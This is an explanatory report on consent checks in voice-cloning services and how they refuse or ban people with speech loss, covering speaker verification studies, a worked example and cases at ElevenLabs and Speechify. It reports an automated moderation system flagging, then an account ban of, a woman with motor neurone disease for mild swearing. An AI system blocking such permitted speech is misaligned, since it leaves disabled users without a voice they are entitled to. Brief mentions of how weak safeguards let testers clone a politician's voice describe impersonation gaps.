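Having customers read a script aloud offers little protection if the service doesn't check what they say. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026), addressed to the FTC and the state attorneys general, alleges that Speechify's Studio product asked customers to read a script but accepted speech that did not match it. According to the complaint, the only other safeguard was a checkbox. The federation is an advocacy group that wants regulators to act, though it did test the product itself. If its claims are right, the script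 did almost nothing to stop impersonators, yet it could have deterred a customer with dysarthria who had no way of knowing that the service would accept any words.

Two months later Speechify tightened the procedure for developers who build cloning into their own apps. Under the old rules, a developer simply sent the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* sets out the replacement:

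1. The developer asks Speechify for a phrase when the speaker is ready to record. Each phrase works once and expires after a short time.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud exactly as it appears.
3. The developer sends that recording to Speechify together with the voice sample.
4. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase, and refuses the request if the speaker is not the person in the sample.

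The company switched off the old procedure on 23 September 2026. It normally gives developers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but it described cloning without a consent check as "a safety liability". Voices that customers had already made still work. The guide does not cover the Studio product, so it doesn't show whether the fault described in the complaint still exists.

Speechify's system can refuse a consent recording because the speaker misread the phrase, the voice is not the one in the sample, or the file is silent, too short or unreadable. The guide's remedies all require more speech: reading the phrase again, having the right person read it, or recording again.

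### A stricter check for the closer copy

PatientDesk AI, which makes Alania-2, asks for more evidence for higher-quality clones. For an instant clone, a customer uploads 3 to 30 seconds of audio and declares that the speaker has agreed. The company stores the declaration with the voice.

A professional clone uses one to five minutes of speech and copies the speaker more closely, so the company also checks that the voice's owner is present. The owner reads a random Turkish sentence in the browser, drawn from about three million combinations and valid for 15 minutes. Speech recognition software must recognise the sentence, and the voice must match the uploaded recordings, with a similarity threshold of 0.45. In one live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

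Saygili and colleagues tested the threshold on 13 consenting speakers, whose recordings gave 84 pairs from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. They report that it rejects 0.5% of same-person pairs and accepts 0.45% of different-person pairs, which is about 11 of the 2,460. The 0.5% can't come from counting rejected pairs, because one rejection among 84 would be 1.2%. Perhaps they estimated it from the spread of the scores.

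Even if all 84 pairs passed, the true refusal rate could plausibly be 3%. The pairs also come from only 13 people, and the paper gives no separate results for impaired speech. The figures suggest that the check works well for ordinary speakers, but they can't show how well it works for anyone else.

A voice vector is biometric data, like a fingerprint. The company asks for separate consent to the comparison, calculates the vectors in memory without storing them, and deletes the uploaded recordings seven days after training.

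According to the paper, instant clones have no live check, so only the customer's declaration guards against misuse. The company does not yet add a watermark, a hidden signal that marks audio as synthetic. It also has no policy for public figures' voices beyond the general requirement of consent.

Requiring the read-aloud check only for the higher-quality clone makes sense if better clones cause more harm. But a caller trying to get money from a frightened grandparent over a bad phone line may not need the higher-quality clone.

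People who can no longer speak can pass only the weaker check, including at ElevenLabs. They get the less faithful clone because they can't read aloud for the stronger check, even if they have hours of good recordings. PatientDesk AI plans to add live verification to instant clones as well. This would close a gap in protection against impersonation, but it would shut these customers out completely unless the company also offered another way to prove consent.

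### Cloning only from live speech

A service can also refuse old recordings and build the clone only from what the speaker says during the session. Resemble AI did this for a customer's first clone when Consumer Reports tested it, and Apple's Personal Voice has users record phrases on the device. This makes it much harder to clone a voice from a video found online, but it can't prove that the speaker knows what the recording is for unless they state its purpose in the recording.

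*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, demonstrates what it calls a voice consent gate. For each session, a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud, about 20 words in all. One gives consent and names the cloning model. The other is an everyday remark about something like the weather or coffee, which supplies a wider range of speech sounds. If speech recognition software finds that the spoken words match the written sentences, the system makes the clone from that same recording.

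The design needs no speaker verification because the consent and the voice sample are one recording. It also produces a clear record of what the speaker agreed to. The paper recommends taking the audio directly from a microphone. It acknowledges that the design isn't foolproof and suggests that later versions could compare voices or check where the audio came from.

The authors mention people who have lost the ability to speak as beneficiaries of cloning, but the basic check can't help them. Someone with dysarthria who read the sentences successfully would get a clone of their present speech, and someone who uses an electrolarynx after a laryngectomy would get a clone of their electrolarynx voice. The authors also describe a variant in which the speaker consents to the use of older recordings. That could recover an earlier voice, but the person would still have to speak, and the service would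 again have to establish that the recordings are theirs.

### Blocked-voice lists

A blocked-voice list rules out certain voices no matter who is asking, whereas a consent check looks for the owner's permission. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a safeguard that detects and blocks clones that sound like prominent public figures. The company's list covers hundreds of candidates, officials and celebrities. Customers who misuse the service can be warned, lose the voice or their account, and in some cases be reported to the authorities.

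The obvious way to build such a list is to store a vector for each listed person's voice and compare every new sample with all of them. The service then refuses any sample that matches one too closely. The check requires no physical action from the speaker, and passing it shows only that the sample doesn't closely resemble any voice on the list. It could stop someone from cloning a president's voice, but it doesn't protect the private citizens whom scammers imitate in fake distress calls.

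Long lists also produce chance matches. At the Alania-2 threshold, 0.45% of comparisons between different people match. If a service compared an ordinary customer with 300 listed voices at that threshold, and the comparisons were independent, the customer would match at least one about 74% of the time (1 − 0.9955³⁰⁰). A list therefore needs a much higher threshold than a consent check, but a higher threshold misses more poor or unusual recordings of the people the list is meant to protect.

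Such safeguards have a mixed record. Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) covered a report that found popular tools would imitate political leaders despite their guardrails. Two years later, the Consumer Federation of America used Speechify Studio to clone Joe Biden's voice from a speech and generated the message from the New Hampshire robocalls in that voice. According to the complaint, the product only required customers to tick a box affirming that they were not submitting a celebrity's or politician's voice.

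A service that relies only on a list will also block the listed people from cloning their own voices. It can't distinguish a senator with ALS who uploads her old speeches from someone trying to impersonate her. It might also mistake a man who sounds like her colleague for someone impersonating that colleague. ElevenLabs concedes in general terms that its safeguards "may mistakenly block good actors".

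### Payment details and identity documents

Payment details link an account to a person, or at least to a card, and customers can enter them without speaking. Consumer Reports recommended that cloning companies collect them, and ElevenLabs requires them. They make impersonators easier to trace, which may deter some, but they don't show whose voice is being cloned.

An identity document goes further, because it shows who the customer is. The Consumer Federation of America wants Speechify to verify identity when people open an account, and gives document checks as one option. But a passport doesn't record its holder's voice, so a stranger can prove his own identity and then upload someone else's wedding speech. The service also needs evidence linking the name on the document to the speaker in the recording, such as a dated video that names the speaker or a statement from someone who knows them.

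ElevenLabs appears to have a procedure that could accept such evidence. Tessl's *PVC Verification*, a third-party guide to the company's developer tools, describes a request for manual verification of a professional clone with supporting documents. This is much less physically demanding than a live reading. The customer or a helper has to photograph and send the papers, and the customer may have to hold still for a picture. But the customer also needs to have the right papers and trust the company with them, and a member of staff has to judge them.

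Some refusals are unrelated to the voice or the customer's identity. Speechify rejects cloning requests from places where it does not offer the feature, and it determines location from the internet address that sends the request. If an app sends requests through its own server, Speechify uses the server's location instead of the user's. A person in a permitted country could therefore be refused because their app's server is in a place where Speechify does not offer cloning.

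### Faces and video

Avatar services make videos in which a likeness of a real person appears to speak, so they have a face to check as well as a voice. HeyGen, one such service, includes consent statuses in the avatar data it gives developers. A status is only as reliable as the check used to set it.

A service of this kind can film the person reading a consent statement and compare their face and voice with those in the uploaded footage. It can also ask for a movement, such as turning the head, to check that a live person is on camera. These checks make it harder to animate a stranger's photograph or to put one person's voice with another's face, but they cannot establish that the person agreed to every later script.

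Facial evidence could help people who cannot speak. They can still look into a camera, and old footage of them talking links their faces to their earlier voices. This helps only if the service accepts the face without a spoken statement. If the service asks them to turn their heads, people with ALS may be unable to do so because the disease can also weaken the neck.

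## Why a person's own voice can fail the check

To pass a live reading, a speaker has to produce enough clear sound, the software has to recognise the right words, and the voice has to resemble the one in the sample. Speech loss can interfere with all of this. Speechify returns a different refusal code for each kind of failure, and its explanations assume a healthy speaker:

| Refusal code | Speechify's explanation | Its advice | Likely cause in someone with speech loss |
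|---|---|---|---|
| Recording unusable | Silence, too little speech or an unreadable file | Record it again | The person can't speak, or speaks too faintly or briefly |
| Phrase mismatch | The speaker misread the phrase | Read it again | The software misheard dysarthric speech |
| Speaker mismatch | The recording is not of the voice in the sample | The person in the sample must read | Illness or surgery has changed the voice since the sample |

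If an app showed the last explanation unchanged, a man who had lost his larynx would read that he was not the person in his own recordings.

### No speech to record

People who cannot speak at all fail the check before any software compares words or voices, because they cannot make the required recording. The video-generation company Runway requires the voice's owner to read a script aloud in its web app, and its *Voice verification* says "there are currently no exceptions made to this practice". OpenAI, which offers cloning from recordings only to eligible business customers, requires a recording of a set consent phrase in a voice that matches the sample recording. Speechify's *voice cloning quickstart* tells developers to plan for "a live speaker at a microphone, not just an audio file".

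A helper cannot read the phrase on the speaker's behalf. Speechify at first had a refusal code for mismatched speakers but did not enforce it, so anyone could read the phrase in their own voice and attach a recording of somebody else. Speechify's *API* notice announced that this would no longer work, even for an account holder reading on the speaker's behalf. The change stops impersonators from using this method, but it also stops a daughter from reading the phrase for her father when he has typed a message asking her to clone his voice, because the procedure does not accept typed consent. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* also rules out any permission "relayed by someone else".

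### The software mishears the words

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct text. On typical speech, commercial systems have a rate below 5%.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on TORGO, a public collection of dysarthric speech. The test used 732 recordings of three words or more by eight people, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS. None of the services had been trained on the individual speakers.

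| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Word error rate, best service | Word error rate, worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Eight people are too few to give reliable averages, and the severity labels come from the collection itself, not from a standard clinical test. People with the same label also differed a lot. Averaged across the services, the error rate was 49% for one severe speaker and 78% for another. Providers have updated their systems since then, so the exact figures will have changed, but the gap between mild and severe speakers is so wide that it has probably not closed.

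A consent check needs the whole phrase, so even a modest error rate can make a speaker fail. Suppose a service required every word of a ten-word phrase to be right, and errors occurred at random. With the best service for each group, a speaker with mild dysarthria would pass about 91% of the time, one with moderate dysarthria 14%, and one with severe dysarthria less than 0.1%. Real errors cluster in the worst recordings, so more phrases would be free of errors than this calculation suggests. A service may also tolerate a few wrong words, though Speechify's guidance doesn't specify how many.

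Word error rate is also a poor measure of whether the speaker said the right thing. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who said "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word and the wrong meaning. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", which has a higher error rate but is plainly the same question, and a strict comparison would reject both transcripts.

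The software sometimes fails in stranger ways when dysarthria is severe. OpenAI's GPT-4o at times transcribed English speech as another language, and telling it to transcribe word for word in English cut its error rate from 60% to 53%. Two systems from Deepgram returned nothing for 14 recordings of severely dysarthric speech. A cloning service that relied on such a recogniser might classify an audible reading as silence and ask the speaker to check the microphone.

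The problem remains even with short, fixed phrases. *Latent Phrase Matching for Dysarthric Speech* (2023) tested Apple's speech recogniser on EasyCall, a collection of short Italian phrases and words spoken by 31 people with dysarthria and 25 without. The average word error rate on the phrases was 53.4% for people with dysarthria and 8.7% for people without it.

Speech recognition systems make considerably fewer errors when they are trained on impaired speech. Zheng and colleagues describe a competition that gave teams recordings from a collection of more than 400 hours of speech by 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. The organisers tested the entries on people whose speech was not in the training material. For those with ALS, a standard version of OpenAI's Whisper got 16.9% of words wrong, while the five best entries averaged 7.4%. All five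 were publicly available models that the teams had trained further on the impaired speech. Most of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's, and the paper does not give the number of test speakers with ALS, so the ALS figures could depend on a few people.

A cloning company could use a recogniser of this kind without weakening its protection against impersonators, since the speaker would still have to say the right phrase in the right voice. The company should also accept a less exact match to the phrase, because the check would otherwise still refuse more than half the attempts. By the same rough calculation, cutting the error rate from 16.9% to 7.4% raises the chance of transcribing a ten-word phrase perfectly from 16% to 47%.

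Software trained on one speaker can do better still, but a cloning service usually deals with each customer only once. Google's Project Relate, for example, needs at least 500 recorded phrases to build a personal recogniser. Even then, the three people with ALS whom Cave followed all found it less accurate in conversation than they had expected. The 2026 paper *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* also concludes that word error rate alone can't show whether such a system is useful to the person.

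Personal recognisers also go out of date. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) followed four people with ALS, chosen because their speech had clearly declined. Recognisers trained on each person's early recordings made more errors as the disease advanced. For one person, adding recordings from the final stage to the training cut the error rate by an estimated 14 to 32 percentage points compared with training on early recordings alone. Someone who passes a phrase check can therefore fail it months later, even if the software hasn't changed.

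### Too slow, too tired or out of breath

Some people could say the phrase correctly if they had more time. ALS lengthens speech sounds and causes more and longer pauses. A 25-word consent statement takes ten seconds at 150 words a minute but 30 seconds at 50 words a minute. A hypothetical 20-second limit would therefore stop the slower speaker, however accurately they read. Oesophageal speech, which some people learn after a laryngectomy, has a related problem. According to *Advancing Electrolaryngeal Speech Enhancement Through Speech-Text Representation Learning* (2026), it tends to come in short, broken utterances because the speaker has so little air.

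Being allowed several attempts may not help someone with ALS, who tires while talking and may well do worse on the third attempt than on the first. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes recording sessions with patients treated for mostly advanced tongue tumours. The sessions averaged only five minutes, yet the researchers had to end some early because the patients found the reading too hard. Runway requires the speaker to read a full paragraph followed by a string of numbers.

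None of these studies measured how often people run out of time or attempts. A service could find out from its own records by comparing how long successful and unsuccessful readings took.

### The voice no longer matches the old recordings

Better speech recognition can't help a person whose voice has changed pass the check, because the service compares the voice separately from the words. The most useful measurements come from people treated for oral cancer, because researchers recorded the same patients before and after surgery.

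In *Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment*, Thienpondt, Speksnijder and Demuynck (2023) used recordings of 57 Dutch patients and 60 healthy people of similar age and sex. The patients read two short texts before surgery, four to six weeks after surgery, four to six weeks after radiotherapy, and six and twelve months after surgery. The researchers cut the readings into five-second pieces and compared them using speaker verification software with a threshold of 0.35.

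| Recordings in the test | Same-person pairs rejected | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery only | 0.73% | 4.26% |
| Before surgery and after surgery | 4.08% | 4.03% |
| Before surgery and after radiotherapy | 7.48% | 3.97% |

Treatment made the software about ten times as likely to reject a genuine match. The chance of it accepting a stranger barely changed, so the extra rejections did not improve security. The threshold was also lenient, letting through about one stranger in 25. A cloning service would probably want a stricter threshold, which would reject more patients.

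At every stage of treatment, a patient's recordings from a single session still matched one another very well, slightly better than the healthy speakers' recordings did. The software was trained on a large collection of ordinary speech, with no special training on patients. It could identify patients from their new voices but could not always match those voices to their old ones.

Halpern and colleagues found much the same in two smaller groups. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the software is as likely to reject a genuine match as to accept a stranger. In six patients with mostly advanced tongue tumours, the rate was 1.0% when all recordings were from before surgery. It rose to 6.4% when the test included recordings from the first month after surgery, and to 3.5% when it included recordings from about six months after. In six patients with early tumours,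 it rose from zero to only 0.13%. Patients with worse speech also had higher error rates.

The team also asked 15 Dutch listeners to judge whether pairs of recordings from the milder group came from the same person. The software gave lower scores to pairs that differed more in severity, but the listeners showed no clear tendency to do so. People may be better than the software at recognizing a voice despite a speech problem, although the test used only 55 pairs and the listeners agreed with one another only moderately.

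The largest study suggests that dysarthria does not itself make people harder to verify when all their recordings date from the same period. Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, used German recordings of more than 3,800 children and adults. Adults with dysarthria had an equal error rate of 2.9%, compared with 3.1% for healthy adults, a difference well within chance. Less intelligible speakers did not have higher error rates either. However, the researchers compared groups of people and did not follow anyone from healthy speech into illness. They had also trained their software on speakers from the same patient groups, and few commercial systems are likely to have been trained this way.

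A newer benchmark, *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), is harder to use. It tested 12 models on TORGO and reports equal error rates of 30 to 33% at every level of dysarthria severity. Speakers without dysarthria had a rate of 32%, so something other than dysarthria must explain most of the error. Five of the models were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart, and the authors warn that they could not verify how all the results came about.

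Their results on acted emotion are more informative. The average error rate was 8% when calm recordings were compared with each other, 19% when fearful recordings were compared with each other, and 26% when calm recordings were compared with fearful ones. So a difference in delivery adds errors even when the speakers' voices are healthy. Someone who reads a consent phrase nervously is at a disadvantage if the sample comes from a cheerful wedding speech, even before illness has any effect.

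No published study appears to have tracked speaker verification scores over the course of ALS, but speech itself can change quickly. Among Tomanek and colleagues' four participants, one went from mild to profound dysarthria in about a year, and another went from moderate dysarthria to no usable speech in around five months. The researchers chose both because their decline was unusually clear. Such changes probably lower verification scores, but nobody knows by how much or how soon.

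There is also no published figure for how a laryngectomy affects voice matching. The patients in both Dutch studies were treated for mouth cancers and kept their larynx, which produces the sound of the voice. An electrolarynx replaces that sound with a mechanical buzz, and the 2026 paper on electrolarynx speech reports that the resulting speech is less clear and loses some of the speaker's identity. Matches with recordings from before the operation are therefore likely to be worse than in either Dutch study.

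All of these voice comparisons used laboratory systems, and none tested a cloning service. The researchers mostly used good equipment to record patients, and Thienpondt and colleagues kept the equipment and texts the same throughout. A customer might have to match a recording from a laptop microphone to a ten-year-old family video. Rejection rates at a commercial service could easily be higher, though better software or a more lenient threshold might lower them.

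### A worked example

Suppose Maria, a teacher, learns in January 2026 that she has ALS. She has several recordings of her lessons from before her speech changed. All scores that follow are invented. Her old recordings score 0.79 to 0.84 against one another, and a reading she makes in January scores 0.76 against them. The service's threshold is 0.60, so she would pass easily, but she puts off making the clone.

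By January 2027 her speech is slow and slurred. She uploads the old lessons and reads the consent phrase on five different days. Her readings score 0.49, 0.46, 0.44, 0.43 and 0.41 against the lessons. The readings score about 0.80 against one another, so her new voice is as consistent as her old one was.

The company considers lowering the threshold for everyone. It takes 200 strangers, has each of them read the phrase, and compares their voices with Maria's lessons:

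| Threshold | Maria's readings that pass | Strangers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 200 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 200 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 200 |
| 0.40 | 5 of 5 | 14 of 200 |

A threshold that reliably admits Maria also admits 7% of strangers, so an impersonator who can get several friends to try the check would soon get through. The score no longer carries enough information to tell whether she is the woman in the lessons.

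### Why trying again often fails

Besides the 24-hour wait or a reset by support, ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* suggests checking the microphone, removing background noise and speaking in the style of the samples. Runway likewise asks whether the speaker used the same microphone, tone and pace.

This is sensible advice for a healthy person with a noisy kitchen or a bad headset. If a poor microphone had lowered someone's score from 0.75 to 0.55, a better one could raise it again. Maria, however, can no longer speak in the style of her samples. Her scores vary by less than 0.1 from day to day and her best is 0.11 below the threshold, so repeating the test does little for her, even if support resets her attempts.

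Speechify acknowledges part of this problem. It says in its notice that rereading the phrase does not help after a speaker mismatch, which is why that refusal has its own code. It then advises having the right speaker read the phrase, which does not help Maria because she is already the right speaker.

Waiting months before trying again can help some people and harm others. In Thienpondt and colleagues' study, patients' voices partly regained their old sound over the year after surgery, so someone refused a month after an operation might pass months later. People with ALS will, on average, do worse on each new attempt. For a person with a recent diagnosis, the safest course is to complete the verification straight away, while old and new recordings still match, even if they don't plan to use the clone for years.

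### When only new recordings count

Maria could pass the voice comparison by uploading a sample of her present speech, if the software understood the phrase, but the clone would then copy that speech. Services that build the voice entirely from what the customer says during the session can only give her this kind of clone, because they don't accept the only recordings that contain the voice she wants back.

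Voice cloning preserves a speech impairment quite faithfully. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) used ElevenLabs to make synthetic versions of the TORGO recordings. Sand Aronsson, a speech and language pathologist, then judged 20 sets of ten recordings from speakers with and without dysarthria. Some sets were real and others synthetic. He correctly identified whether the speech was dysarthric in all 20 sets, but mistook six of the 15 synthetic sets for real speech. The researchers wanted this result because they were producing material for training and research.

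The experiment converted existing recordings into other voices, so the original timing and pronunciation carried over. A clone that reads typed text might reproduce less of the speech damage, though Ian Barry's first synthetic voice was still slow and blurred.

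## Documented refusals and bans, and what they cost

Very few people have publicly described being refused or banned by a voice-cloning service. In the best-known case, ElevenLabs banned Joyce Esser when she already had a working clone, apparently over something she had typed for it to say. Her case is the least typical, because the others were refused at the check that tests whether a voice belongs to the customer.

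| Person | What stopped them | How it ended | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco van Hylckama Vlieg, 2024 | Voice check: his voice no longer matched his samples | Staff approved the clone by hand | The company |
| Todd Neva, 2024 or later | Voice check: his speech had changed | He passed after several attempts | His wife |
| An unnamed man, date unknown | Voice check: he could no longer speak | The company accepted documents instead | His wife, retold by Todd Neva's wife |
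| Joyce Esser, reported in 2025 | Content moderation | The company apologised and restored her account | Esser herself, to a reporter |

All four cases concern ElevenLabs, probably because so many people with speech loss use it, often with free licences they get through charities. The cases don't show that the company refuses more people than its competitors do.

### People whose voices failed the check

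In spring 2024, a respiratory virus damaged Marco van Hylckama Vlieg's voice shortly before he was due to speak at the Imagine AI Live conference, so he decided to give the talk with a clone of his voice. According to ElevenLabs, he uploaded an hour of recordings for a professional clone but failed the live voice check because his voice no longer matched the recordings. The company's moderators approved the clone manually, and he used it for the talk.

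The refusal is hardly in doubt, since the company that ran the check describes it. The other details come from a customer story on a company website, which describes the review as quick without giving a time and doesn't mention what evidence the moderators asked for. Vlieg's voice loss was also temporary. If the moderators had turned him down, he could have cancelled the talk and tried again once he recovered, an option that someone with ALS or without a larynx doesn't have. His case shows that a voice's real owner can fail the check and that by 2024 staff could overrule the software, but not that they would have acted as fast for someone with ALS who had no conference to attend.

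Todd Neva's experience is closer to what most people with speech loss would face. He has ALS and is paralysed below the neck. He can still talk, though softly, and somewhat nasally when he wears his ventilator mask. His wife, Kristin Neva, describes how he made his clone in *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS*. He had more than four hours of old recordings from an audiobook and some radio spots for their church. His only trouble was with the voice check, which he passed after asking for help and making multiple attempts.

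This is a first-hand account by someone with no obvious reason to exaggerate. He does not explain how support helped, so they may only have reset his attempts. He presumably still sounded enough like the audiobook for an occasional reading to pass.

In the same column, Neva retells a social media post by another wife, whose husband could no longer speak. He had once been a trainer at his company, and its human resources department still had hours of recordings of him. To pass verification, the couple had to send extra forms, including a doctor's statement that his voice was unintelligible, and the wife had to prove her own identity. The voice-cloning company then allowed the clone, and she heard her husband speak for the first time in a year and a half. The story is second-hand and has no names or dates, so it is weak evidence on its own.

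It does fit what clinicians and charities now advise. TalkLink's *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (2026), a guide from a New Zealand organisation that supports people with communication aids, tells readers to collect a medical report, proof of identity and a consent form before they open an account. If the live reading fails or their voice has changed since the recordings, they will need manual approval for the clone. Bridging Voice, the American charity through which Todd Neva got his licence, also directs people who no longer speak, or no longer sound like their recordings, to manual verification.

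These instructions are better evidence that refusals are routine than any one story is, because organisations seldom write guidance for problems they never meet. But they don't include counts of refusals. Bridging Voice has helped thousands of people with ALS get licences since 2024. If, hypothetically, one in ten of them failed the live reading, hundreds of refusals would be missing from the public record.

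Guidance can also deter people from applying. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning FAQs* tells people who still speak well not to wait, because they will need their natural voice to pass the verification step. That is good advice for them, but someone who has already lost their speech could read it, conclude that they are too late, and never apply, which nobody would record as a refusal.

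### The ban on Joyce Esser

Joyce Esser lives in Britain and has motor neurone disease. She cloned her old voice from recordings and spoke by typing into a device. One day she typed "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!" for her husband, and then "I'd better get my knickers on too!!!" The next day ElevenLabs warned her about inappropriate language and told her not to do it again. The day after that, in her words, "a human banned me!!!!"

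Jessica Hamzelou reported the case in MIT Technology Review in February 2025, and *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the main passages of her article. Esser contacted ElevenLabs, which apologised and restored her account. Neither the blog post nor VICE's *Disabled Woman’s AI Voice Clone Was Banned* gives the length of the ban.

The company gave little explanation for the ban. When Hamzelou asked why it had banned Esser, a representative referred her to the prohibited-use policy, which VICE found did not clarify the decision. Fast Feed's *A woman made her AI voice clone say “arse.”*, a machine-written summary, adds that the company had no policy against swearing and that its head of partnerships, Dustin Blank, cited an unspecified breach of the terms of service. The summary gets another central fact wrong, so this is weak evidence.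 Perhaps a filter mistook "get your arse in gear" for a threat, but the mention of knickers is harder to explain.

Esser described the ban to a reporter, Hamzelou, and the company's apology and reversal confirm that it happened. Hamzelou still found it unclear why ElevenLabs had banned Esser.

Jules Rodriguez, whom Hamzelou interviewed for the same article, swears on stage through his ElevenLabs clone in much stronger terms than Esser used, and has had no warning. This makes the decision to ban Esser look even odder. Rodriguez lives in Miami, has ALS and performs stand-up comedy. He made the clone in June 2024 after trying traditional voice banking, which he thought sounded unnatural, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює голоси людей, які більше не можуть говорити* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Science News podcast. The company may have treated two customers differently for the same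 conduct, or something other than swearing may have led to Esser's ban.

Later versions of the story confuse the two people. Fast Feed wrongly reports that ElevenLabs banned both of them. VICE correctly notes that Rodriguez was never banned, but it wrongly places Esser in South Florida and says a company representative promised her that the warning would have no consequences. That promise is best left out of any retelling. Anyone counting bans from summaries like these could easily count two instead of one.

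ElevenLabs acted on Esser's text, under its rules about what customers may say, and nobody suggested that she was using somebody else's voice. Her case therefore can't show how well the company's voice check works, but it does show what can happen after a person has passed every check. An older ElevenLabs safety page, written around the 2024 elections, describes automated systems that scan what customers generate and either block it or flag it for human moderators, which is consistent with the sequence Esser reported. A human reviewer corrected the software's mistake in Vlieg's case, whereas in Esser's, if her account is right, a human reviewer turned a warning into a ban.

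On the same page, the company said it would permanently ban users who broke its policies. The ElevenLabs page that has replaced it mentions bans for "persistent or serious violators", and someone who made two mild remarks to her husband would be unlikely to meet that description.

Customers can't always tell which safeguard has stopped them. Sync, whose product uses ElevenLabs to generate speech, has a help page about an error message its users see, *Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"*. According to the page, the message can mean that the voice resembles a public figure's, that it imitates restricted or copyrighted material, or that the text is harmful or inappropriate. But the message mentions only the voice and suggests trying a different one. A person with speech loss who saw it after typing a rude joke might think the company no longer accepted the voice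 as theirs. Sync doesn't describe such a case, but the wording would make it hard for anyone affected to report accurately what had happened.

### What a refusal costs

A refusal causes the longest delay when it makes someone stop recording. About six years before he made his clone, Todd Neva signed up with another voice-banking service while his speech was still strong. Its quality checks repeatedly rejected his recordings, and he eventually gave up. The checks were meant to ensure clean audio, not to prevent impersonation, but the effect was the same. He was lucky that he kept his speech and had read an audiobook aloud. One person in Tomanek and colleagues' study lost all usable speech within about five months. Giving up for half a year would have left that person with only whatever old recordings the family could find.

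The 24-hour wait that ElevenLabs imposes after failed attempts is a small delay by comparison. A person can, and probably should, keep recording while a company considers their case, because their voice may deteriorate before staff approve a clone. But people may stop recording if they take the refusal as final or are too tired and discouraged to continue.

Financial costs are harder to attribute to refusals. Sonya Sotinsky, an architect in Arizona, lost her tongue and larynx to cancer in January 2022, after recording as much of her voice as she could in the five weeks between diagnosis and surgery. KFF Health News' *Cancer Stole Her Voice* reports that she spent $3,000 on her first speaking technology, which sounded flat and robotic, and that her insurer refused to reimburse her. She made a far better AI clone in 2024 and pays $99 a month for it. No safeguard refused her, so her bills are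 evidence only of what people pay without a free licence. Bridging Voice values the licence it arranges at about the same amount, $1,200 a year. Someone who failed the check at a free service and had to buy a clone elsewhere could face similar costs, but none of the four people in the record reports having done so.

Esser lost a clone she was already using, but she still had other ways to say what she needed. During Hamzelou's reporting, the two communicated by email, speech, text-to-voice tools and a writing board. VICE's remark that the company was "quite literally taking away her voice" is true of the voice she had come to use as her own.

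How much the difference matters depends on the person and on who is listening. Sotinsky used a robotic synthetic voice for more than two years before she had the clone. People strained to understand the older voice and often stopped paying attention. With the clone, she says, doctors and nurses took her more seriously, and she could take a full part in planning treatment when her cancer came back. A ban during that treatment would have taken away a voice that was both clearer and more like her own. Her account is one woman's impression, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from being understood and how much from sounding like herself.

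The risk lasts as long as the person depends on the company. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice Cloning*, customers can't export their clones or use them elsewhere. Only saved phrases work without an internet connection. Free licences for people with permanent voice loss last five years and can be renewed, according to ElevenLabs' *Expanding access*. Many people with ALS die within five years of diagnosis, but others live much longer, and a person who has lost their larynx may need the voice for decades.

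The free licence also has a monthly limit. In August 2024 it was 500,000 characters, with a charge of $0.24 for every further thousand, according to the Scott-Morgan Foundation. Few people who type with their eyes would come near it. Casey Harrell, whose brain implant let him produce about 410 sentences a day, would reach it in a 30-day month if his sentences averaged 41 characters, or seven or eight words. The foundation explains how to switch off the extra charges, but a heavy user who did so would presumably lose access to the voice before the end of the month.

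The computer scientist Felienne Hermans, whose father died of ALS, writes in *Who owns your cloned AI voice* that Esser's ban reminded her of people whose eye implants stopped working after the manufacturer went bankrupt. The comparison is only partly fair, because an implant is hard to replace, while someone who has kept their original recordings can take them to another cloning company. But they would also have to pass that company's check, and by then their voice may have changed further. Bridging Voice recommends also having a traditional banked voice, which sounds flatter but would keep working if the online account closed.

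A warning can also change what people say, even when no ban follows. This would be a serious loss for Sotinsky, because sarcasm and profanity are central to how she talks. Curses and filthy sayings were among the largest groups of phrases she recorded before surgery. "When you can't use your voice, it is very, very frustrating," she told KFF Health News, complaining that other people project a personality onto you when that happens. A person who leaves out the rude part of a joke to avoid triggering a filter suffers a similar loss, though a much smaller one.

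Nobody appears to have measured how often AAC users censor themselves in this way. Neither account of Esser's case describes how she spoke after she got her clone back, but the ban probably had some effect on her, since she had only just recovered her voice. Sotinsky's recorded curses offer a way around the problem, because a file played from one's own phone doesn't pass through a company's text filter.

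### Why these cases can't give a false refusal rate

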